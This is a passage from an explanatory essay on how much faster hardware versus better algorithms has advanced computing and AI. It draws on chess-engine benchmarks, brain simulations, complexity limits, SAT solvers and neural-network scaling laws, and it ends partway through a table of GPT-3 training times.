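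Hippke gave every version one gigabyte of memory, which almost nobody had in 1994, so the experiment may have overestimated how well old machines played. In a follow-up the next year, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he reported that memory size appears to change Stockfish's rating by only a few points. One reader pointed out that he may also have slightly underestimated old machines. Processors have improved faster than memory, so old machines wasted less time waiting for data.

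The follow-up also tried the reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware. A first attempt with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, gave no usable measurement because Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster over those years, and this speedup closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap. He attributed the rest to better algorithms. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split between hardware and algorithms might differ at tournament speed.

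The 2013 program could therefore play at the 2021 standard if given enough time. If the factor of 32 also holds for longer games, it would need about an hour and a half to find a move as good as one the newer program finds in three minutes. Reaching that standard didn't require new ideas, although they greatly reduced the computation needed.

Other readers doubted how far the result extends beyond chess. The large overhang that Hippke showed existed when IBM built Deep Blue does not mean that one exists now for some unsolved problem. One reader noted that for a task as simple as adding two numbers, the obvious program is already close to the best possible, so there was never any overhang. Hippke suspected that even in chess, better algorithms would never save more than a factor of 1,000 on slow machines. He also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow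 hardware, and wrote that no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car.

Another reason not to conclude that fast hardware was unnecessary is that developers need it to test changes quickly. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and Hippke found that a useful comparison takes at least 100 games. At three minutes per move, a game of 40 moves by each side lasts four hours, so 100 games would have taken 17 days on a 486. A machine 1,500 times faster can play the same games in about 16 minutes. The finished program could have run on a 1994 computer, but developing it on one would probably have taken far longer.

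### Simulated brains

The human brain looks like an ideal subject for the slow-run test, because it is a working system that nobody has to invent. A sufficiently accurate copy would work, however slowly it ran. In *The brain, solved*, Gawrylewski says the brain has more than 86 billion neurons, linked by about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other.

Most of the large simulations use spiking networks. The program stores a few numbers for each neuron, including its voltage, and updates them in small steps of simulated time. When a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike. After a delay, the spike raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it reaches, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse.

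The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of roughly human size in 2005, and *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his account. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a later run on Japan's K computer, and R&D World reported in 2018 on improved software for the JUQUEEN supercomputer in Germany. In 2025, GeekWire covered a simulation of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The slowdown factors follow from the time each machine took to simulate one second:

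| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Time for one second | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1 quadrillion | 27 processors | 50 days | 4.3 million |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes | 2,400 |
| JUQUEEN, older software | 0.52 billion | 5.8 trillion | JUQUEEN supercomputer | 28.5 minutes | 1,710 |
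| JUQUEEN, 2018 software | 0.52 billion | 5.8 trillion | JUQUEEN supercomputer | 5.2 minutes | 312 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | Up to 32 seconds | 32 |

These factors don't measure how fast hardware improved, because the networks differ in size and detail. The factors also depend heavily on software. In the two JUQUEEN rows, better data structures made the same simulation more than five times faster on the same machine. The Fugaku model has far fewer neurons than the others, but each is a tree of hundreds of connected compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

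Medical Xpress described the K computer's network as 1% of the brain's. The network had 2% of the brain's neurons and about 10% of its synapses, by Gawrylewski's figures. The 1% figure is right for synapses only if the brain has about a quadrillion of them, as Izhikevich assumed.

Simulations of small networks already run faster than biology. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that a model of a cortical microcircuit, a small patch of cortex, ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips.

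At the other extreme, simulations have now reached the size of the whole human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (linked computers) of China's LineShine supercomputer. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* (Tangermann) reports that a team in Germany led by Markus Diesmann has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex.

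### What the simulations did, and what they lacked

If the K computer's network had been able to answer a question that takes a person ten seconds, it would have needed less than seven hours. A simulation running 32 times slower than real time would take about five minutes. People could easily wait that long, so slowness cannot explain why none of these simulations has shown anything like human thought.

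Izhikevich's network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, patterns of electrical activity also found in real brains, and groups of its neurons switched between active and quiet states. The single simulated second was too short for much else, and the network could not learn because the synapses in this version did not change with experience. The blogger who reproduced Izhikevich's account in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* said it sounded like a great achievement, but was interested in modelling the smallest, simplest and "slowest brain that exhibits intelligence". Such a brain would pass the slow-run test, but Izhikevich's large, slow simulation did not exhibit intelligence.

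The mouse model contains much more biological data. Its cell properties come from the Allen Cell Types Database and its wiring from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The Allen Institute presents the model as a way to test ideas about disease, attention and the spread of seizures, and does not claim that it behaves like a mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the work, called it "only the first step" in another Allen Institute account.

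Brain simulations most lack an accurate wiring diagram. Scientists completed the first map of a fruit fly's brain in 2024, and Tangermann reports that it contains 54.5 million synapses. The human brain has nearly two million times as many. CerebroSim derives its wiring from magnetic resonance scans, which divide the brain into small blocks. Each block contains so many neurons that the scans can show how strongly regions are connected, but not which neuron connects to which. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that detailed data remain scarce, and that nobody can yet record individual spikes across a large part of the brain and also capture its exact anatomy.

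In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram discussed the objection that nobody could reproduce the connections among 100 trillion synapses without measuring them. The critics are right about the measurement, according to the article, but Markram hoped to work around the problem by combining what scientists already knew about the brain at different levels, from genes to behaviour. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny remains doubtful. He told New Scientist that researchers can make brain-sized simulations, but not "simulations of the brain".

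A network with the right number of neurons but the wrong connections is a different program. Similarly, two computers with the same number of transistors and the same amount of memory can do different things, such as playing chess and calculating wages. A faster supercomputer would simulate the wrongly wired brain in less time, but the result would be just as useless. The slow-brain argument in the previous section assumed an accurate copy of one person's brain, and nobody has the data to make one.

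Size may still matter in its own right. Diesmann says large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". If so, even a perfectly wired microcircuit that runs 22.7 times faster than biology cannot substitute for a whole brain, and the slow-run test has to use the full network. That test is possible only if the full network fits into the machine.

### The memory floor

Slowing a program down reduces the number of operations a machine must perform per second, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data the machine must hold. For a brain simulation, most of this data describes synapses. If there are S synapses and each takes b bytes, the program needs

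M = S × b bytes of memory,

and time does not appear in the formula. The memory floor is the smallest amount of memory with which the program can run at any speed.

What the program must record sets a rough minimum for b. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or about five bytes, and another byte can store the synapse's strength. Compression could reduce this somewhat, but real simulations have used more. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), at IBM, filled 144 terabytes of memory with a network of 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Gizmodo reports that each synapse in the K computer's simulation took 24 bytes. According to Medical Xpress, the whole run used about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes), which is 96 bytes per synapse with everything else included.

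Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 10^14 to 10^15, so a whole brain would need:

| Bytes per synapse | Memory for 10^14 synapses | Memory for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (rough minimum) | 0.6 petabytes | 6 petabytes |
| 16 (IBM, 2009) | 1.6 petabytes | 16 petabytes |
| 24 (K computer, synapses only) | 2.4 petabytes | 24 petabytes |
| 96 (K computer, everything) | 9.6 petabytes | 96 petabytes |

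LineShine has 576 gigabytes of memory per node, so the 18,432 nodes that ran CerebroSim had about 10.6 petabytes in total. That is enough for the smaller number of synapses, though only just at the K computer's overall rate of memory per synapse. No machine in 1976 had that much memory, so nobody could have simulated a human brain then by storing its synapses in memory, even if they had been willing to wait centuries.

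Izhikevich's simulation on 27 processors seems to contradict this. At six bytes per synapse, his network would have needed over 200 terabytes for each processor. A program can avoid storing the connections by recalculating them whenever it needs them, using a fixed rule that always gives the same result. CerebroSim does this too, replacing memory with extra computation. But the method works only if a short rule generates the wiring. A real brain's synapses also reflect what the person has learned, such as French, and presumably no short rule would reproduce that knowledge.

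Storing the synapses on disks also gets around the memory limit, but makes the simulation much slower. Suppose each disk holds 20 terabytes and reads 250 megabytes per second. Then 1,200 disks would hold the 24 petabytes needed for a quadrillion synapses, and reading all of it once would take about 22 hours. If the simulation needs every synapse about once per simulated second, it would run at least 80,000 times slower than real time. The slowdown would be greater in practice, because spikes require reading synapses in an irregular order, which is slow on disks. Still, meeting the memory requirement is mostly a matter of money today, whereas in the early decades of AI it was much closer to an absolute limit.

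The same limit can apply to small networks. The microcircuit ran faster than real time on four chips, the fewest that could hold it in memory, so the same program could not have run on three at any speed.

### When a failed test means little

The test has a clear result if somebody produces a slow version that works. If nobody has produced one, the result is harder to interpret, and insufficient memory is only one possible explanation.

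A program can also run too slowly for anyone to debug it. Moravec's 1976 essay proposed a machine made of up to a million small processors that exchange messages. He considered testing the design by simulating it on an ordinary computer, but called this "next to useless". The simulation would need more memory than ordinary computers had, so it would constantly have to fetch data from disk, and he could try only trivial programs at that speed. He thought building a medium-sized version would be a better use of people's time. In principle, a design that works would also work slowly, as McCarthy's standard requires, but its designers might never find the mistakes in a version that slow.

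Slow successes may also be missing because nobody has a reason to build them. A speech recogniser that takes a week per sentence has no customers, and few researchers could build a career on one. Even if somebody built one, people might not count it as a success, just as a chess program that takes an hour per move can't win a tournament. Language models now run on PCs from the 1990s, but only because enthusiasts ported them after others had developed them on modern hardware. Scientists who simulate brains accept simulations that run thousands of times slower than a real brain because late results are still useful, so slow versions are more likely to exist in their field than in robotics, for example.

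A slow version is also harder to test when the task involves acting on the world. A slow vision program can process a photograph for 44 hours, but a slow driving program can't be tested on a recording, because its steering should change what it sees next. It needs a simulated road that slows down to match it. If the simulation is inaccurate, the program may fail for reasons unrelated to speed, or it may succeed in the simulation and then crash a real car.

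The lack of a slow version is therefore stronger evidence when somebody could easily have made one. In 1976, a single run of a vision program would have taken 44 hours on a machine Moravec already used, or about three hours on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Many people wanted the result, so the lack of a demonstration was good evidence that nobody had the program. In the 2005 simulation of the human brain, one simulated second took 50 days, the machine could not store the synapses, and nobody knew the wiring. That simulation's failure to think is almost no evidence about whether an accurate copy of a brain would have thought, given enough time.

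## Working out how much more a faster machine can solve

Some programs pass the slow-run test only on small problems. A route-planning program may take all night to find the shortest delivery route for 20 stops when its owner wants 200. A faster machine will handle more stops in the same night, but how many more depends on how fast the work grows with each extra stop.

### From speed-up to problem size

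Suppose a program needs c × n^a operations for a problem of size n, where c and a are constants. Comparing every pair among n documents takes about n²/2 comparisons, for example, so a is 2. Let n be the largest problem that today's machine finishes by the deadline, and m the largest that a machine k times faster finishes. The faster machine performs k times as many operations in the same time, so

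c × m^a = k × c × n^a, which gives m = k^(1/a) × n.

In many search programs, each extra unit of size multiplies the work by a constant b, and the cost is c × b^n. Then

c × b^m = k × c × b^n, which gives m = n + log k / log b.

A faster machine multiplies the size of problem you can solve in the first formula, but only adds a fixed number of units to it in the second, whatever n was. OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, a programming textbook, describes a program whose running time doubles with each unit added to the problem size. If the program can solve a problem of size 1,000 in an hour, a machine ten times faster can solve one of size 1,003 in the same time.

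Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, worked out the gains for machines 100 and 1,000 times faster. The last column applies their figures to a program that can now handle a problem of size 50:

| Cost grows as | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | New size, starting from 50, at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 50,000 |
| n² | 10 times larger | 31.6 times larger | 1,581 |
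| n³ | 4.64 times larger | 10 times larger | 500 |
| n⁵ | 2.5 times larger | 3.98 times larger | 199 |
| 2^n | 6.64 units more | 9.97 units more | 60 |
| 3^n | 4.19 units more | 6.29 units more | 56 |

The formulas also give the speed-up needed to go from size n to size m in the same time. It is (m/n)^a if the running time grows as n^a, and b^(m−n) if it grows as b^n. If the route planner's running time grows as n³, going from 20 stops to 200 requires a machine 1,000 times faster. If the running time doubles with each added stop, it requires a machine about 10^54 times faster, which nobody will ever build.

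How many more units a faster machine can handle depends heavily on the base b. If b is 1.015, so that each unit adds only 1.5% to the work, a machine 1,000 times faster handles 464 more units. But even with this small base, the work eventually becomes very large. University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity* points out that 1.015 to the power of 1,000 is 2.9 million.

Timing a program at several problem sizes can show which formula applies. If doubling the size always multiplies the time by eight, the time grows as n³. If each extra unit of size multiplies the time by the same factor, the time grows exponentially. The test sizes should be close to the sizes of interest, because small ones can mislead. In an example by Garey and Johnson, a machine performs a million steps per second. At size 20, a program that needs 2^n steps takes one second and a program that needs n⁵ steps takes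 three. At size 60, the n⁵ program takes 13 minutes and the 2^n program takes 366 centuries.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys in chess

A chess program looks ahead by listing its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead one more half-move (one move by one player) multiplies the number of positions by about 35.

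Programs avoid much of this work by pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that wins a piece for the opponent, it can reject the new move without looking at the other 34 replies. In the ideal case, when the program always tries the best move first, it has to consider every move for one player but only one reply for the other. Two half-moves then multiply the work by 35 instead of 35 × 35, so each half-move multiplies it by √35, or about 5.9. A machine 1,000 times faster looks ahead by a further

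log 1,000 / log 5.9 = 3.9 half-moves.

A program that examines 200,000 positions per second gets through 36 million in three minutes, enough to look nearly 10 half-moves ahead with ideal pruning. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million per second, it could look nearly 14 half-moves ahead in the same time, but only about 7 without pruning. Ideal pruning therefore doubles the depth. Doubling it with hardware alone would take a machine 36 billion times faster than Deep Blue. In general, a better method that lowers the base from b to b′ multiplies the size of problem that can be solved by log b / log b′, while a faster machine only adds to it.

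The same calculation helps explain why Go was harder for computers. A Go board has 361 points, so early in the game, searching each additional half-move takes at least 19 times as much computation, and a machine 1,000 times faster can search only 2.3 half-moves deeper.

Four extra half-moves are worth a lot in a game. Thompson, Ge and Manso report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, a machine 1,000 times faster would gain 600 points, enough to score about 97% against the slower machine.

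### Bremermann's limit

The Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass.

His argument starts from the energy that a computer needs to represent data. By Einstein's equation, a mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, telling two energy levels apart takes longer the closer together they are. Combining these, a computer of mass m can process at most

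mc² / h bits per second,

where h is Planck's constant. This comes to about 1.4 × 10^47 for one gram, which Bremermann rounded up generously. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits. *Transcomputational* is a name for problems that need more than this, according to *Transcomputational Problems*, a draft blog post.

Problems beyond this limit are easy to state. Bremermann cited an estimate that chess has 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10^3,000 possible patterns. He also described finding the best setting for 300 switches, which have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. By his figures, a planet-sized computer could just manage to check them all if each check took only one bit of processing, but it could not do the same for 310 switches. The exhaustive check of a neural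 network described earlier reached 80 bits in two weeks. Bremermann's computer could do about 10^69 times as much processing, but it still could not exhaustively check four times as many bits.

Bremermann concluded that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. He thought faster computers would help a great deal, but that researchers would also need "refinements" and "tricks". His conclusion has held up well. Chess programs beat the world champion after examining a tiny fraction of those 10^120 sequences, and programs that recognise handwriting don't compare every possible pattern of pixels. His limit rules out exhaustive search for such problems, so solving them takes a method that avoids it.

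### Does complexity put a ceiling on AI?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues that machine intelligence will not run away exponentially, because even exponential improvements in hardware cannot overcome computational complexity, the steep growth in the computation needed as problems get larger. He still expects AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

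If computers double in speed every two years, a program whose running time doubles with each unit added to the problem's size can handle one more unit every two years. Exponential growth in hardware speed therefore produces only slow, steady growth in problem size. Some running times grow even faster. A route planner that tries every possible round trip must check about 6 × 10^16 of them for 20 stops, and a machine 1,000 times faster could handle only 22 stops in the same time.

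Walsh acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI programs can often manage with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he thought heuristics had limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this kind of argument works only if the tasks an AI faces are as hard as the worst case and the AI must solve them exactly. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem. Trying every route through 30 cities would take about 140,000 years at 10^18 routes per second, yet researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities. For a world map with 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

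People can also change a problem to avoid the difficult part. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor.

The essay's point about constant factors is weaker. Complexity theory ignores them, although careful programming and specialised chips can make the same method run many times faster. This matters a great deal if the computation required grows as n² or n³. If it doubles with each added unit, a further 1,000-fold speedup lets the machine handle only about ten more units, and the essay accepts that such growth eventually outweighs any constant speedup.

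The argument that small advantages can pay off greatly is strongest for contests. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, while the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, had peaked at 2,882. That gap implies that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches, if we ignore draws. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% every year can become very rich. But many tasks have no opponent, and a small improvement in those may be worth little.

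The technologist Ramez Naam, whom the essay quotes, applied the size formula to intelligence. He argued that if designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have reasoned that an AI with twice the ability can handle a design √2, or 1.41, times as large, and 1.41 is 70% of 2. The essay objects that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. It could also use more computers. The formula gives how much larger a problem a machine can handle by a deadline, and Naam had no measurements showing that designing a mind gets harder at this rate.

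McCarthy gives the most important reply for human-level AI, which is that people may solve particular cases of hard problems quickly but "can't solve them quickly in general". If people can do their jobs without solving the worst cases quickly, a machine can do the same jobs without solving them quickly either. Walsh's argument may therefore show a limit on how far AI can exceed people, but it gives no reason to expect AI to stop below human level.

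### Satisfiability: hard in theory, often easy in practice

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT to check chip designs and software. With n variables there are 2^n choices. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast general method for SAT would provide one for every problem in NP, a large class made up, roughly, of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers think none exists.

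SAT-solving programs rarely need to try every combination of values. Setting one variable often forces the values of others. If a series of choices leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a rule that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 case in which a planning program solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice.

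Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared the effects of better solvers and better computers. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, using the same 200 formulas and a limit of 15 minutes each. The table shows how many formulas each solver finished:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
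| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, because the new solvers did slightly better on the old computer than the old solvers did on the new one. The table also shows that the gains from each depend on the other. The best result was 73 formulas with an old solver on the old computer, 93 with new hardware alone, 106 with new solvers alone, and 195 with both. Grasp solved only three more formulas on hardware twenty years newer.

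The formula for exponential running time predicts roughly this result. The smaller the base b, the more units a given speed-up adds, so a better method also makes faster hardware more useful. But the new computer also had 128 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.5, and programmers may have designed the newer solvers for such machines. Fichte and colleagues warn that other sets of test formulas might give different results. They also left out many recent formulas that were too large for the old computer.

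When Fichte and colleagues ran a modern solver on test formulas from the early 1990s, it solved most of them in under a second, but it still hadn't solved some large formulas about a parity problem after 15 minutes. Garey and Johnson wrote in 1979 that nobody knew how to predict which exponential methods would run quickly in practice. McCarthy similarly wrote in 2007 that success seemed to depend on properties of problems that nobody had identified precisely. To find out whether a particular SAT problem is feasible, one usually has to run a good solver on it.

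The solvers are still improving. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition, testing each new version for speed and checking its answers. The paper reports that some of the resulting solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition. Using computing power to find a better method, as was done here, could increase the size of solvable problems more than using it to run a longer search.

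### What more computing power bought in five fields

Problem size is only useful if it improves results. Thompson and colleagues collected decades of records from five fields and compared the performance of programs with the computing power they used. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase brings the same gain:

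| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each forecast length | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
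| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The straight line means that steady progress takes exponentially more computing power. The American weather agency NOAA would need about 1,000 times as much to make a three-day forecast one degree more accurate, and 1,000 times as much again for the next degree. NOAA's computing power has grown by about 50% a year, so each degree takes about 17 years.

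This happens even though the computation a weather model needs doesn't grow exponentially. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The computation therefore grows as n³, so 1,000 times the computing power makes the model ten times finer but only one degree more accurate.

The percentages do not show how much of the progress hardware caused. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades, and forecasters gained satellites, so part of the progress that the fitted line attributes to computing power came from these other changes. Thompson and colleagues say that the share they attribute to computing power includes the new algorithms needed to use it. As a rough check, Hippke's figures for chess show that the same Stockfish program gained about 175 points for every tenfold increase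 in hardware speed, compared with 242 in the historical records, where the programs changed too.

Thompson and colleagues base their argument that computing power was a cause mainly on tests by people in these fields. NOAA, for example, can test whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying by letting a forecast that has to finish in one hour run for two. Such a test is good evidence that more power helps, but it can't confirm a figure like 88%.

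The quality of the data also varies widely. The protein-folding result rests on five systems, because almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computation they used. Two of the five are versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which used new methods as well as more power. In oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues had enough trustworthy data only for BP, and they first removed a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year that they attributed to the easy wells running out. The gain of 43 points cannot continue for long, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Go has far more data and the lowest share, 49%. A new search method greatly improved Go programs in 2006, which may explain part of the difference.

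Much, but not all, of this growth came from falling hardware prices. Thompson and colleagues found that every field had long periods in which spending on computers rose by orders of magnitude. If prices stopped falling, NOAA would have to spend ten times as much on computers to gain the next third of a degree, and a hundred times as much for the one after that.

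## Judging problems where the program must be found by training

Timing a program, or working out how much larger a problem it could handle, requires having the program, and for many AI problems nobody does. No one has written rules that reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, and in 1976 McCarthy cited the lack of any such program in arguing against Moravec. The main objection to the programming view is that people don't have to write the program, because a computer can find it. Faster hardware would then lead to new capabilities by making the search practical.

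### How a computer finds a program

The usual way to find such a program is to train a neural network, which is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training repeats the same few steps:

1. Give the network an example, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and calculate its output.
2. Measure the error, meaning how far the output is from the right answer.
3. Work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The standard method, backpropagation, does this for all the parameters in one pass backwards through the network.
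4. Move each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Go on to the next example.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop methods for training neural networks, describes training as showing a machine examples instead of programming it (slides for *Deep Learning Hardware*, 2019). Each round of training changes the network only a little, but developers repeat it over thousands or even trillions of examples (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*).

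The smallest possible case has one parameter, w, which multiplies the input. Suppose the input is 2 and the right output is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is

2 × (2w − 6) × 2 = −16,

so raising w reduces the error. If each step moves w by a tenth of the slope, w becomes 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. The next step takes w to 2.92 and the error to 0.03. The procedure is closing in on 3, although nobody typed in a 3.

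Training searches for a good program without checking every possible one. LeCun's 1989 network for reading digits had about 9,760 parameters. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10^2,938 combinations, far more than Bremermann's planet-sized computer could check. Training found a good combination after 167,693 presentations of training examples, though there is no guarantee that it was the best one.

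A longer training run ends with different parameter values, and therefore a different program. Suppose a developer stops training early and the network classifies a 7 as a 1. Giving the network more time to process the image won't correct the error, but further training may, because it changes the network's calculations.

A larger network can also do things that a smaller one cannot do with any parameter values. The one-parameter network can only multiply, so it can't turn 2 into 6 and also 3 into 8. If the developer gives it a second parameter to add to the result, training can find the rule "double the input and add 2".

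### LeCun's digit reader, 33 years later

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated LeCun's 1989 experiment, which makes it possible to compare the effects of faster hardware, newer methods and more data. Training the original network took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 small pictures of digits. Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster.

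| Version | Training pictures | Errors on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's re-run with similar methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Newer methods, same size of network | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Older methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The small difference between the first two rows comes from the data and settings, not from speed. The original pictures no longer seem to exist, so Karpathy made similar ones from a later collection, and he had to guess some settings that the 1989 paper left out.

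The newer methods cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32 on about 2,000 test pictures. Karpathy changed how the program measured error and adjusted parameters, randomly shifted the training pictures by a pixel, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage it from memorising its examples. The improved version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. LeCun could have trained it for that long, so for this problem McCarthy's emphasis on better ideas looks right.

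More data also helped, but took more computation. Going through 50,000 pictures 100 times means 5 million presentations, 30 times the original number. The 1989 workstation would have needed about three months, and somebody would have had to label the extra pictures.

Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He thought that further large gains would need a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. He also knew which ideas had worked, whereas a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, with each trial taking up to 12 days.

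### What a scaling law predicts

If researchers train many networks of different sizes, they can fit a curve that relates error to training compute. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

C is the compute used in training, in FLOP. L is the loss, a measure of error. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. A is a constant that depends on the method and the data, and α (alpha) determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C grows.

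A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 200. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and found an exponent of 0.093, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by

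10^(−0.093) = 0.81.

Halving it takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much compute. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data, found an exponent of 0.154, and with that exponent halving would take only 90 times as much. Predicting the gain from a thousandfold speed-up therefore requires an exponent measured on the kind of data and network in question.

The law predicts a model's average error on text like its training text, but it doesn't predict which tasks the model will be able to do, such as translating a contract. In the runs by Gundlach and colleagues, a model trained with 10^15 FLOP had a loss of about 5.3. Extending their curve to 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives a loss of about 2.5, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 12.

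A small reduction in error can also make a large difference. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% it finishes 12% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and never corrected. The improvement is gradual, but someone who tested only the weakest and strongest models would see them go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

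Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base Google DeepMind's safety planning partly on the assumption that general abilities won't jump suddenly while compute and research effort rise gradually. That assumption is compatible with the 20-step example, since each increase in compute would bring only a modest gain. But a scaling law for loss doesn't prove it.

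### The data must grow too

Training compute depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. A common approximation, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) use in *GATE*, a model of AI's economic effects, is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples, or tokens for a language model. The 6 counts about two operations per parameter to calculate the output and four to work out the adjustments.

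Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute by increasing network size and the amount of training text by the same factor. With a computer 100 times faster, developers would therefore train a network ten times larger on ten times as much text. With a computer a million times faster, they would need a thousand times as much text.

For some problems, the supply of training data matters more than speed. A program that learns Go can generate new games by playing against itself, so faster hardware also provides more data. But if a disease has only 400 recorded cases, faster hardware can't provide more for a program learning to recognise it. Training also requires some way to measure error, which is easy when predicting the next word of a text and much harder when choosing a business strategy whose results take ten years to appear.

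### Ten million years of training

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Rounded to 3 × 10^23, this would have taken:

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
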